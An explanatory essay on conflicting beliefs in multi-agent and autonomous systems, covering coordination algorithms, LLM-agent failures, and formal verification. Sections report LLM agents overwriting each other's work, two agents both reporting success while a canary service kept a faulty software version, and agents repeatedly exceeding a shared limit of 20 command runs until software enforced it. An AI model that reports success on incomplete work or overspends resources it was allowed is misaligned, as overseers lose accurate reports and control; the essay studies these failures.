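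Even if the robots know each other's estimates, they might not meet. Each might go where it expects the other to go, the first to the tunnel and the second to the bridge. They also need a common rule for choosing, such as averaging their estimates. The average here is 0.6, so both go to the bridge. Averaging can hide a disagreement, but here even meeting at a closed bridge is better than not meeting.

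### Two automatic systems on one aircraft

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on February 25, 2009. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, had been relying on the left altimeter, while the autopilot, which steers, relied on the right one, which was working.

The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left altimeter showed a height of −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle therefore reduced power as if the aircraft were in the last phase of landing. The autopilot was still following the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct path down to the runway. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the autopilot compensated for the lost power by raising the nose. This kept the aircraft on the path but slowed it until it stalled. Nine people died and 120 were injured.

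An aircraft about to touch down can sensibly cut its power, and one still on approach can sensibly follow the glideslope with enough power to keep flying. Flight 1951 combined the power setting from the first plan with the steering from the second. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) likewise describes the faulty altimeter as making the two systems diverge.

The conflict was one of several causes. Air traffic controllers had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and the crew neglected or dismissed signs that they should abandon the landing. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, treats the accident as an "automation surprise", in which a system does something that its users don't expect. Using the same altimeter for both systems would have removed the conflict but not necessarily the danger, because that altimeter could have been the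 faulty one.

### When different beliefs lead to the same action

Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, give a condition under which a conflict of beliefs does not split a team. Let $J(b, a)$ be the score that a robot with belief $b$ expects from the joint action $a$, which specifies what every robot does. The robots share the same scoring rule, and each picks the joint action with the highest expected score:

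$$a^*(b) = \arg\max_a J(b, a)$$

Two robots with beliefs $b_1$ and $b_2$ are action-consistent if

$$a^*(b_1) = a^*(b_2)$$

The robots can expect different scores and rank the other options differently, but they need a common way to break ties, because a robot that puts $p$ at exactly 0.5 could go to either meeting place.

A robot can't check this condition directly, since it doesn't know the other's belief. It can, however, work out which beliefs the other might hold. Suppose that both meeting robots start with an estimate of 0.8, and then each takes one reading of the bridge with a sensor that is wrong a quarter of the time. A reading of "open" raises a robot's estimate to 0.92, and a reading of "closed" lowers it to 0.57. Kundu and colleagues' test has three steps, shown here for a robot that read "closed":

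1. The robot finds the best joint action for its own belief. Its estimate is 0.57, so it favors the bridge.
2. It does the same for every reading that the other robot might have. The other's estimate must be 0.92 or 0.57, and both favor the bridge.
3. It considers every reading that the other robot must allow for in its own case. These give 0.92 or 0.57 again, so the other robot can also be sure of the bridge.

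Both robots go to the bridge without exchanging a message, even if one estimates 0.57 and the other 0.92.

If they start at 0.6 instead, the possible estimates are 0.82 and 0.33, which favor different places. The test fails, so one robot has to send its reading. If the first robot reports "open", the second combines this with its own reading and gets either 0.93 or 0.60, while the first stays at 0.82. All three figures favor the bridge, so one message is enough, even though the robots' estimates still differ. If the first robot had reported "closed", the second would have an estimate of 0.60 or 0.14 and would have to report its reading too.

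Kundu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of two robots searching a disaster area for victims. They ran each set-up ten times from each of three starting beliefs, with 200 steps per run. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest of the averages for the three starting beliefs. The relaxed version of the method allows some risk of a mismatch.

| Set-up | Messages | Steps with different joint actions | Computing time |
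|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 86.5–90% | 1.2–1.3 seconds |
| Share every reading | 400 | 0% | 1.2–1.4 seconds |
| Share only if the test fails | 238–250 | 0% | 13–18 seconds |
| Relaxed test | 167–175 | 0–1% | 53–409 seconds |

The exact test saved about 40% of the messages and never allowed a mismatch, but it took roughly ten times as long to compute. The relaxed test was even slower because the robots went longer without sharing data, and the number of possible readings multiplies with every step since they last shared it.

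The figure of nearly 90% for robots that share nothing overstates the harm. A joint action specifies a move for both robots, but each robot carries out only its own part. Suppose the first robot chooses a joint action in which it goes north and the second goes east, while the second robot chooses one in which the first goes south and the second goes east. Their choices count as inconsistent, yet the robots go north and east, which is the joint action the first robot chose.

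The guarantee covers only two robots that know each other's past actions and sensors and whose messages arrive instantly and without errors. Agents with unreliable messages face the coordinated attack problem. Consistent actions may also be wrong, as when both robots go to a bridge that is closed. Action consistency ensures only that the chosen action is the best one under each robot's current belief, and in one run the robots did somewhat worse than robots that shared everything. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025), a later paper on teams that see only part of their environment, also pursues guarantees about performance.

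A team could always act consistently by fixing one joint action in advance, such as meeting at the tunnel. But it would then score 6 even when both robots were 99% sure that the bridge was open and could expect to score 9.92 there.

### When an agent should suspect a conflict

Contradictory information inside one agent can also be harmless. Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, describe a self-driving car, A, with another car, B, approaching from behind in the next lane. A's radar indicates that B is fast, while its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, indicates that B is slow. If A's only goal is a slow and comfortable drive, it can stay in its lane until B has passed, whichever sensor is right.

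The contradiction matters if an obstacle ahead forces A to change lanes. A should move over after B passes if B is fast, but before B passes if B is slow. No single plan suits both cases, so A needs to find out which sensor is right, which it can do by asking B for its speed.

Damm and colleagues define when an agent should suspect a conflict, using only what that agent believes. A starts with the most valuable goals that it could be sure of achieving if B helped, in every situation it considers possible. Let $(\delta_A, \delta_B')$ be a joint strategy that achieves them, where $\delta_A$ is A's part and $\delta_B'$ is B's. A believes that it is in a possible conflict if, for every such strategy, B might prefer a different one:

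- In at least one situation that A considers possible, another joint strategy $(\delta_A', \delta_B)$ achieves B's goals, as A understands them.
- If A follows $\delta_A$ while B follows $\delta_B$, they don't achieve all the goals of both.

The meeting robots fit this definition, although they have the same goal. If the first robot plans for both to go to the bridge, the second might plan for both to go to the tunnel, and they won't meet if each follows its own plan. The same could happen if the first robot plans on the tunnel and the second on the bridge. Even with identical beliefs, they would be in possible conflict unless each knew which plan to expect from the other.

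The definition can raise needless alarms, because it counts every situation that the agent considers possible, however unlikely. It can also miss real conflicts. For example, if both of A's sensors wrongly showed that B was slow, A would not consider the possibility that B was fast.

To resolve a suspected conflict, Damm and colleagues have the cars share what they have observed, then their plans, and then their goals. If that fails, the cars negotiate over which goals to give up. Each step reveals more or requires more cooperation, so the cars stop as soon as they have a plan that works. For example, B may be fast now but far enough away to brake before it reaches A. A can't tell from B's current speed whether B will brake, but once B promises not to slow down, A can safely plan to move over behind it. This order fits Homola and Patkos's suggestion that agents should resolve conflicts about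 facts before conflicts about goals.

### Plans that every agent can accept

Agents that discuss their plans first are less likely to collide, but they may fail to act at all. Belesiotis (2012), in *Argumentation-Based Methods for Multi-Perspective Cooperative Planning*, considers agents that share a goal but have incompatible views of their surroundings or of what their actions do. A cautious agent won't agree to a plan it believes is useless or dangerous.

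In Belesiotis's example, two agents have to guide a robot to an exit. One proposes a short route past a fire, and the other a longer route. The short route is unsafe because it passes flammable objects, and a locked door blocks the longer one, but each agent knows of only one of these problems. They make no progress if each defends its own plan, but by pooling what they know, they can find a plan that neither had proposed, in which the robot first picks up what it needs to unlock the door and then takes the longer route.

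Belesiotis calls a plan acceptable if it follows from the agents' combined beliefs and they can defend it against every objection that those beliefs support. "The door is locked" defeats the original longer route, but not the plan that includes unlocking it. The agents only have to settle disagreements that lead to an objection, so they can leave a dispute about the color of the door unresolved.

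The method assumes that the agents use the same vocabulary, so it can't help if "exit" means different things to them. Agents whose beliefs directly contradict each other may also need to know how credible each source is. The method's plans are sequences of single steps, so it doesn't handle agents that act at the same time.

### The case for tolerating conflict

Some researchers have argued that designers shouldn't try to remove every conflict before agents act. Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill set out an early version of this view in *Functionally Accurate, Cooperative Distributed Systems* (1981). Systems at the time usually gave each program complete and consistent data, which takes a great deal of communication. Lesser and Corkill proposed letting programs work with incomplete and possibly wrong information and exchange tentative results until the team reached an acceptable answer. They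 considered this approach for interpreting sensor data, controlling traffic lights and planning.

Suppose two listening stations are tracking a truck. The first station's recordings fit a truck on road A or road B, and it rates A as more likely. The second station's recordings fit road B or road C, and it rates C as more likely. Their best guesses conflict, but road B is the only one that fits both sets of recordings. The stations can find it if they send each other their full lists of possibilities, marked as tentative. If each sends only its best guess, they have only A and C to compare.

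The example works because the stations observed the same truck. If their information didn't overlap, one station could accept a wrong result from the other without detecting the error. The stations also had time to compare results before anyone acted on them. The autothrottle on flight 1951 reduced power without first comparing its altimeter's reading with that of the other altimeter.

Julia Galliers went further in *The Positive Role of Conflict in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (1990), arguing that conflict is a useful part of cooperation. To correct another agent's mistakes, an agent must control its own beliefs rather than accept whatever it hears. It can then object, and the resulting argument may change either agent's mind. Mansuri and colleagues' work on language models supports this, since they found that discussion helps little when agents hide their dissent.

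A conflict can help or hurt the meeting robots. Suppose the bridge is closed. Two robots that both put its chance of being open at 0.9 will go there and score 2. If the second robot's estimate is 0.3 and the two can talk, the disagreement gives them a reason to check the bridge. They then meet at the tunnel and score 6, minus the points deducted for checking. If they disagree but can't talk, they score 0. Galliers's argument therefore depends on agents noticing that they disagree, giving their reasons, and being willing to change their minds before they have to act.

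### Agents that overwrite each other's work

Teams of language-model agents often work on the same files or records at the same time. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how one agent can erase another's work without noticing. Two agents read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function and saves the whole file. The other fixes a bug elsewhere, then saves its own copy over the first agent's version, which erases the faster function. Database researchers call this a lost update. Something similar happened in the DynamoDB outage, when one program applied an old plan over a newer one.

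Language-model agents are especially prone to this because they may think for minutes between reading a file and changing it, while the change itself takes milliseconds. Sending a correction doesn't always help, because it may arrive after an agent has started on the original plan.

Yang and colleagues cite results from a coding system called CAID. It succeeded on 63.3% of tasks when each agent had its own copy of the files and there were checks when the copies were merged. Without separate copies, the agents succeeded on 55.5%, slightly less than a single agent's 57.2%.

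In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to the same record, with each new version replacing the last. Work disappeared without warning in all 20 trials. The set-up contained nothing to prevent this, so the trials show that the agents didn't avoid the problem by themselves, but they don't show how often it occurs in systems with some protection.

Khan's remedy, S-Bus, applies optimistic concurrency control, using an automatic log of what each agent reads. In a larger set of trials, it preserved all 40 of the agents' contributions per trial, compared with 10 without it. But keeping every agent's work also kept their disagreements. When several agents wrote one text together, the result contained contradictions in every case, compared with 85.6% of cases when later versions replaced earlier ones.

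Khan's other tests show that outdated views can often have no consequences. In one planning task without S-Bus, 590 of 639 changes came from agents whose view had diverged from the current records. In a separate test, each agent wrote its own part, and a language model judged the results coherent in every case, whether the agents' shared information was fresh or outdated. The tests used different tasks, so they can't be compared directly, but the number of outdated reads evidently doesn't measure the damage they cause.

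### Results that no order of work could produce

Two agents can interfere with each other without changing the same thing. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a case on a live cluster, a group of computers that run a company's services together. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" for one of them, which is a trial copy that will later receive a small share of the traffic. The canary had to use the same software version as the original. The agents interfered as follows:

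1. Agent A listed the services and found the three that needed repair.
2. Agent B read the software version of one of them, which was still the bad one.
3. Agent B created the canary with that version.
4. Agent A repaired the three services on its list, which didn't include the canary.

Both agents reported success. Agent A noticed the canary in its last check but decided it was outside the task. The bad version would have gone unnoticed until the canary started receiving traffic.

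If the agents had taken turns, the canary would have ended up with the right version in either order. If Agent A had gone first, Agent B would have copied the repaired version, and if Agent B had gone first, Agent A would have found the canary and repaired it along with the rest. Lyu and colleagues therefore test correctness by serializability, a standard from database research. A run is serializable if the agents could have seen the same information and produced the same final state by working one after another in some order, which was not possible in the canary run.

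Forbidding agents to change the same items, a common precaution, would not have prevented the error, which came from what Agent B had read. Agent A changed only existing services, and Agent B only created a new one.

The two standard ways for databases to ensure serializability are locking an item while someone is using it and optimistic concurrency control, which restarts a job if its version check fails. Both suit jobs that take milliseconds, but an agent may hold a lock for minutes or lose minutes of work to a restart. In ten test workloads with frequent conflicts, locking made the team only 4% faster than agents working one at a time. Restarting made it 7% slower and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Agents without coordination were fast but passed only 13% of trials.

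CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' own system, fixes an order for the agents in advance but lets them work at the same time. When one agent changes something that another relied on, the system notifies the second agent, which decides whether its plan still holds and redoes only the affected steps. If changes happen in the wrong order, the system undoes and reapplies them. CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of agents working one at a time and was 1.4 times as fast.

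This is close to Lesser and Corkill's idea, since the agents start with possibly outdated information and repair their work later. The agents must be able to undo every change, but they can't undo a payment they have sent or an order they have shipped. They must also judge which changes matter, and in Lyu and colleagues' tests, a cheaper model got this wrong in 5% of trials.

Serializability removes only the conflicts that come from timing. If one agent's rules require a room to be at 20°C and another's require 23°C, the agents can repeatedly undo each other's work even when they take turns.

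### A budget that nobody controls

Correct and current information does not always prevent conflicting actions. Heng tested a planner, an executor and a verifier on a task from the TeamBench benchmark, with a shared limit of 20 command runs. The agents exceeded the limit in all five attempts, using about three times as many runs as allowed, although no single run was a mistake.

Heng then showed the agents a live count of the runs used, and they still overspent in four attempts out of five. When the surrounding software refused the 21st run, the agents stayed within the budget in all five attempts, and their average progress on the task didn't fall. Five attempts per set-up are too few to tell whether showing the count helped, but the effect of enforcing the limit is unlikely to be due to chance.

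The count was available to every agent, so conflicting knowledge alone doesn't explain the overspending. Each agent could see a good reason for its next run, but the limit applied to the whole team and no agent was responsible for it. Heng also suggests dividing the budget in advance. If the executor had 8 runs and each of the others had 6, for example, no agent would need to know how many runs its teammates had used. But each quota would still have to be enforced, and any runs an agent didn't need would be wasted.

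### How common these failures are

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known count of failures in teams of language-model agents. It sorts them into 14 types, using a classification called MAST. In the latest version, which covers 1,642 logged runs with models such as GPT-4o, about 32% of the labeled failures were misalignment between agents. An earlier version put this share at 37%.

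Much of this category has little to do with conflicting knowledge. Its largest type, at 13.2% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can happen to an agent working alone. None of the 14 types is itself a knowledge conflict. The closest are failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, and ignoring another agent's input, which together make up 9.55% of all failures, or about 30% of the category.

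Even that figure is only a rough guide. An agent can ignore a teammate's input without disagreeing with it, and a conflict can also cause a failure listed under another type in MAST, such as straying from the task. Yang and colleagues, using the older figure of 37%, link the whole misalignment category to outdated reads and inconsistent records, but the breakdown doesn't support so broad a claim. The runs also come from models that are now old, so the shares may differ for current teams.

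## Why verifying each agent does not verify the team

An automatic forklift and an automatic cart approach the same junction in a warehouse. Engineers have proved that the forklift crosses safely if the cart waits for it, and that the cart crosses safely if the forklift waits for it. Both proofs are correct, but each vehicle's program relies on the other to stop, so neither stops and they collide.

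Let $W_c$ mean that the cart waits until the forklift has crossed, and $W_f$ that the forklift waits until the cart has crossed. Let $S_f$ and $S_c$ mean that the forklift and the cart cross safely. The engineers have proved

$$W_c \rightarrow S_f \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_f \rightarrow S_c$$

and together these imply

$$(W_c \wedge W_f) \rightarrow (S_f \wedge S_c)$$

This does not prove that the team is safe, although it appears to. Both vehicles always cross, so $W_c$ and $W_f$ could both be true only if each vehicle went before the other, which is impossible. An "if" statement with an impossible condition is true whatever its conclusion, so this one would still be true if the engineers replaced "both cross safely" with "both crash".

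### Proofs that rely on other agents

Engineers often verify a large system one part at a time, because the number of possible states of the whole system grows rapidly with the number of parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they first prove that each part does its job under stated assumptions about the other parts. They then prove that the other parts make those assumptions true, which is called discharging the assumptions. At the junction, the engineers skipped this second step. If they had tried to discharge the forklift's assumption that the cart waits, they would have found the error, because nothing in the cart's program makes it wait.

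Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give an example that includes this step. One robot searches a collapsed building for a trapped person, and another lifts the rubble. The argument has three parts:

- The searcher's program guarantees that if the searcher believes it has found the person, it eventually sends the lifter a message.
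- The lifter's program guarantees that if the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes that the person is free.
- Every message from the searcher reaches the lifter. This is an assumption about the radio link.

Dennis and colleagues checked each robot's program separately, then combined the results by logical deduction to show that if the searcher believes it has found the person, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. The only remaining assumption is about the radio link, and it is an explicit part of the theorem.

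Contradictory assumptions are easier to find than false ones. A program can detect the contradiction between $W_c$ and $W_f$ from knowing that both vehicles cross, without examining how either one decides when to stop. Suppose the cart's engineers had assumed only that the junction is empty when the cart arrives. This is compatible with $W_c$, since the forklift might already have passed, so comparing the assumptions reveals no problem, even though the vehicles will still collide if they arrive together.

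Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose the engineers change both programs so that each vehicle waits until the other has crossed. They can now prove that the forklift eventually crosses if the cart does, and that the cart eventually crosses if the forklift does. Each guarantee satisfies the other's assumption, yet both vehicles wait forever. Circular reasoning can be sound for a guarantee such as "no collision so far", if each moment's safety depends only on earlier moments, but it is not sound in general for a guarantee that something will eventually happen.

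### Tests on the agents' rules

If agents reason from explicit rules, engineers can look for some of these problems before the agents run. In 1997, O'Leary, in *Verification of Multiple Agent Knowledge-based Systems*, extended the usual checks on a single expert system to several agents whose rules interact. These tests assume that each agent's own rules are free of errors, so they look only for problems between agents:

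| Problem | How to recognize it | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Agents draw different conclusions from the same condition | If a customer cancels, refund the payment; if a customer cancels, give store credit |
| Circularity | Rules from different agents form a loop | A change to an order leads to a review, which changes the order again |
| Subsumption | One agent needs more conditions than another to reach the same conclusion | If goods are damaged, give a refund; if goods are damaged and the customer has returned them, give a refund |
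| Unreachable conclusion | No goal or rule makes use of a conclusion | The stock agent labels some pallets "slow-moving", but nothing depends on the label |
| Isolation | An agent has no rules, or no variables, in common with any other | The returns agent describes damage in terms that no other agent uses |

Suppose the stock agent reviews any order whose record has changed, and requests a credit check for any order under review. When anyone requests a credit check, the sales agent adds the result to the order's record. That changes the record, so the stock agent reviews the order again and the loop repeats. Neither agent's rules contain a loop by themselves, so checking each agent separately would not reveal this one.

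A designer may choose subsumption so that one agent decides faster than another. In the refund example, however, one agent could promise money that the other won't yet approve.

O'Leary distinguishes two levels of isolation. Agents that share no rules can still exchange information about variables they share. If they share no variables either, they have no basis for an exchange. Sharing no rules seems a weak warning sign in the warehouse, where the agents have different jobs. An agent can also look isolated only because its builder chose different names, so it helps to count how often each name occurs. In a knowledge base for an astronauts' maneuvering unit, Christopher Landauer found 40 uses of "thrusters" and one of "thruster", which suggests the single use was a mistake.

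A loop can run through any number of agents, so looking for loops could mean comparing the rules of every possible group. Ten agents form 1,013 groups of two or more, and 20 agents form more than a million. O'Leary avoids this by pooling all the agents' rules in one set. If each agent's own rules are sound, the pool contains a conflict, a loop or a subsumed rule exactly when there is one between agents, so a single search is enough. Pooling saves the most work for loops, because a conflict between two rules involves only two agents, and ten agents form just 45 pairs.

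Pooling also prevents false alarms about unreachable conclusions, since an agent may draw a conclusion that only another agent uses. It doesn't help with isolation, because the pool doesn't show which agent each rule came from. Pooling treats every conclusion as available to every agent, so if the stock agent never sends a conclusion to the agent that needs it, the pooled rules will look complete but the work won't get done.

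When several agents need the same rule, O'Leary recommends keeping it in a shared central repository, so that anyone who changes the rule has to change it only once. At Knight Capital, by contrast, a technician had to update eight copies of a program and missed one.

All of these tests need a common ontology. O'Leary calls a system whose agents have different ontologies "autonomous chaos" and considers it virtually impossible to tell which of their rules are similar.

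The conflict test also covers only single rules, not chains of them. Suppose three agents have one rule each:

1. The sales agent: if the customer is a hospital, ship the order today.
2. The stock agent: if the order contains glass, wrap it by hand.
3. The packing agent: if an order needs wrapping by hand, ship it tomorrow.

Under these rules, a hospital that orders glass should receive its goods both today and tomorrow. The test misses this conflict because no two of the rules have the same condition. To find it, a program has to work out what follows when several facts are true together. Twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, although a good solver can rule out many of them at once.

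Even a complete check of the rules would have missed the disagreement over 40 and 100 units, because it came from a leaking pipe, which could have burst long after the engineers finished checking.

### When agents are wrong about each other

An agent that asks another for help needs to know what the other can do. Lamb and Preece's *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using COVERAGE* describes a tool that checks this before the agents run. COVERAGE extends COVER, an earlier program that checks a single knowledge base for errors.

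The tool treats each agent as having two layers. The agent's domain knowledge consists of the rules it needs for its own job. Its cooperation knowledge covers its dealings with other agents. This includes a list of the tasks it offers and a list of the tasks it believes other agents offer, with the inputs and outputs of each. COVERAGE looks for four classes of anomaly:

| Where the anomaly lies | Example |
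|---|---|
| Within an agent's domain knowledge | The stock agent has two rules that contradict each other |
| Within an agent's cooperation knowledge | The stock agent has faulty rules for when to ask for help |
| Between an agent's cooperation knowledge and its domain knowledge | The stock agent offers delivery dates for all products but has no rule for frozen goods |
| Between the cooperation knowledge of different agents | The sales agent expects a delivery date if it sends a product code, but the stock agent also needs the quantity |

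Lamb and Preece call the frozen goods and the missing quantity kinds of "breach of contract". In both cases, an agent relies on a promise that another agent can't or won't keep. The sales agent may have correct information about every product in the warehouse and still never get a delivery date, because its information about the stock agent is wrong.

COVERAGE also lets developers declare that certain facts can't occur together, such as a person being male and pregnant. The tool can then detect a conflict between two conclusions even if neither negates the other.

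However, the tool doesn't compare one agent's domain rules with another's. If the stock agent refuses to ship when a payment is late but the sales agent ships anyway, both can pass if each is consistent and describes the other's abilities correctly. Checking O'Leary's aggregated rule set would expose this conflict, but that set doesn't include what the agents expect of each other. A team of rule-based agents therefore needs both checks.

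Confirming that an agent can do everything it offers is the step that takes the most computation, because COVERAGE has to consider every chain of reasoning the agent's rules allow. Lamb and Preece argue that this is manageable because the chains tend to be short in practice. They had not yet evaluated the tool on real-world systems.

They also acknowledge that the tool doesn't check how agents behave while they run, including how they make and revise plans as they exchange messages. The number of possible interactions is usually vast or infinite. They suggest making the verifier an agent itself, so that it can check the others as they work. Such a verifier would also have only a local view.

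### Checking what agents know

Model checking examines how a system behaves over time. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. A program called a model checker then works through every state the system can reach and tests whether a formula holds.

To check statements about knowledge, researchers use models called interpreted systems. Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2009), in *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, describe the standard version. Each agent has a set of local states, a set of actions, a protocol that determines which actions it may take in each local state, and a rule for how its local state changes. A global state $g$ combines the local states of all the agents with the state of their environment. Let $l_i(g)$ be agent $i$'s local state in $g$. The formula $K_i p$, "agent $i$ knows $p$", is true in $g$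 if

$$p \text{ is true in every reachable } g' \text{ with } l_i(g') = l_i(g)$$

An agent knows whatever is true in all the situations that look the same to it. Suppose the model contains one state in which the shelf holds 100 units and another in which a leak has reduced the number to 40. The sales agent's record shows 100 in both states. By this definition, the sales agent doesn't know how many units there are, even in the state without a leak. If the stock agent's scanner always works, the stock agent does know how many there are.

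Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022), in *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the same idea to computer programs in which each agent sees only certain variables. Their agents also remember every past value of those variables. Memory can add knowledge, since an agent that saw a stock record fall from 160 to 100 knows that it changed, while an agent that sees only the current figure doesn't.

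MCMAS, a model checker developed by Alessio Lomuscio and others, can test statements about what agents know, how that changes over time, and what groups of agents can bring about. An engineer looking for knowledge conflicts could have it check whether the system can ever reach a state in which the stock agent knows $p$ and the sales agent knows not-$p$.

But the answer is always no, however badly the agents disagree. The actual state is always among the states that look the same to an agent, so under this definition too, agents can know only true things, which cannot contradict each other. The checker's answer is therefore not evidence that the agents agree.

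One solution is to ask about beliefs instead. In the checker that Dennis and colleagues use, an agent believes a statement if it follows from what the agent's program has stored, even if the statement is false. The stock agent can then believe there are 40 units while the sales agent believes there are 100, and a checker can search for states in which this happens.

The conflicts the checker finds depend on how the engineer models the agents' inputs. If both agents always receive the correct figure, the checker will find no conflict, but if each can receive any figure at any time, it will find every conceivable conflict, including many that could never happen in the real warehouse. To get a useful answer, the engineer has to describe realistically how the inputs can go wrong.

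### Putting faults into the model

Ezekiel and Lomuscio provide such a description by adding faults to a correct model. Their program takes a model written for MCMAS, one agent's variable, and a type of fault. It can invert the variable (true becomes false), leave it stuck at its current value, or change it at random. It also adds a "fault injector", an extra agent that decides when the fault occurs. The checker considers every choice the injector could make.

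They tested this on a simple protocol in which a sender has to transmit one bit, a 0 or a 1, over an unreliable link. The sender keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until it has the bit and then keeps sending acknowledgements. If $r$ means that the sender has received an acknowledgement, the protocol should satisfy

$$r \rightarrow K_S(K_R(\text{bit}=0) \vee K_R(\text{bit}=1))$$

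at all times. In words, once the sender has an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit. MCMAS confirmed this for the correct model, even though the link can lose messages.

Ezekiel and Lomuscio then inverted the variable that records whether the receiver has the bit. The receiver could now acknowledge a bit that had never arrived, and MCMAS found that the property no longer held. They also found that the system could not recover, because the sender stops sending as soon as it receives an acknowledgement. The sender would continue to act as if the receiver had the bit.

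The sales agent's figure after the leak resembles a stuck variable, because it stays at 100 when it should fall to 40. Other conflicts fit these three fault types less well. None of the three turns newton-seconds into pound-seconds, for example, so an engineer would have to think of that error and add it by hand. The program also injected only one fault at a time, so it could miss a failure that needs two, such as a wrong stock figure together with a lost correction.

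Larger teams are also harder to verify. Rakib (2011), in *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents*, studied agents that reason from rules and send each other messages, and found that standard model checkers were unlikely to handle problems of a reasonable size. Rakib addresses this partly by replacing some of the agents with short descriptions of their external behaviour. The checker then has far fewer states to examine, but its result is reliable only if the descriptions are accurate. If engineers replace the cart with the description "waits for the forklift", they reintroduce the problem from the junction example.

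### Judging agents by their beliefs

Dennis and colleagues argue that the most important thing to verify about an autonomous system is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. A traditional safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. They replace it with a property of the agent's beliefs:

$$\square\, \neg\mathit{bad} \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \square\, B_a \neg\mathit{bad}$$

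The square means "at every future moment", so the new formula requires agent $a$ to always believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent misled by a faulty sensor can satisfy this formula and still cause an accident.

They accept this with good reason, because nobody can model the real world in full, and a theorem about a detailed model depends on many assumptions that users may never notice. An agent's choices are finite, so a program can check all of them. Engineers can then add assumptions about the world explicitly, one at a time. For example, Dennis and colleagues proved that, on a grid of nine squares, the rescue searcher either believes at some point that it sees a person or eventually believes it has visited every square. If its sensors and motors also work correctly and the person doesn't move, the searcher will find the person.

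The checker gives the agent every combination of the inputs that the engineers include. For a car with automatic cruise control, the inputs included reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time, which a faulty sensor might send. Dennis and colleagues proved that the car accelerates only if it believes it is at a safe distance from the car ahead, whatever combination of inputs it receives. Verification can therefore show that an agent behaves sensibly even when its information is contradictory.

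Dennis and colleagues also used the method to find mistakes in a satellite control program that its developers had already tested in simulation and on hardware. The program didn't handle some situations, such as a thruster reporting a new fault just after the satellite had repaired it.

For a team, however, sensible choices are not enough. Suppose the forklift enters the junction only if it believes that the cart will wait, and the cart enters only if it believes that the forklift will wait. Both programs pass, because neither vehicle ever makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. To prove that they won't collide, engineers also need to connect belief with fact. For the forklift, the missing statement is

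$$B_f W_c \rightarrow W_c$$

meaning that if the forklift believes the cart will wait, the cart really will. Whenever two agents' beliefs contradict each other, at least one belief is false, so at least one statement of this kind is false too. A knowledge conflict therefore removes exactly what a proof about the whole team needs, while leaving the proofs about the individual agents intact. The two automatic systems on flight 1951 were in a similar position, since each responded sensibly to the altimeter it relied on.

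The rescue robots could fail in the same way. In the simplest version, the lifter concludes that the person is free once it has moved the rubble. If the searcher reports the wrong square, the lifter will clear the rubble there and believe it has freed the person. The person is still trapped, but the theorem about the two robots remains true because it concerns what the lifter believes.

The satellite example shows that, even in careful work, a proof about a team can rely on assumptions that the proofs about its members don't guarantee. Dennis and colleagues proved that, if its plans succeed, a single satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. They also proved a theorem about a lead agent, a program that assigns positions to four satellites but doesn't control one itself. The lead agent eventually believes that the four have formed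 a line, provided that every satellite given a position eventually reports that it is holding it. A satellite with a thruster it can't repair satisfies the first theorem but may never send that report, in which case the second theorem doesn't apply.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they left thruster failures out of the team analysis to save computing time. Checking a single satellite took 10 seconds when its thrusters always worked, and about 79 minutes when any of the three could fail. They also worked out which messages an agent might receive by reading the other agents' programs, so the analysis doesn't cover corrupted messages, unknown agents, or malicious agents that send conflicting messages.

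### Whether cheaper proofs help

Proofs about software used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects, but AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude models proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

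EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs about the libraries cover 239 entry points, the places where test programs feed data into the libraries. The proofs show that, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and on a model of a particular type of processor and operating system, the programs finish without crashing or misusing memory. If another program sends one of these libraries a 100-megabyte file, the proof is still correct but does not cover what happens.

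Faster proofs should make it much easier to check the assumptions that agents make about each other's programs. Engineers may skip proving an assumption because the proof is long and often about someone else's code. If it takes hours instead of months, they can attempt it for every assumption and repeat it after every update. At the junction, they would soon learn that they can't prove the cart waits. They could also routinely check whether all the assumptions in a system can be true together.

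Making proofs easier to produce helps much less when the disagreement is about the world. Suppose the forklift's engineers assume that traffic in the main corridor has priority, and the cart's engineers assume that traffic in the side corridor does. A program can show that these assumptions conflict, but someone at the company has to decide which rule applies. A proof also cannot establish whether a shelf holds 40 units or 100. Faster proving could make matters worse if engineers collect hundreds of theorems without reading the assumptions behind them.

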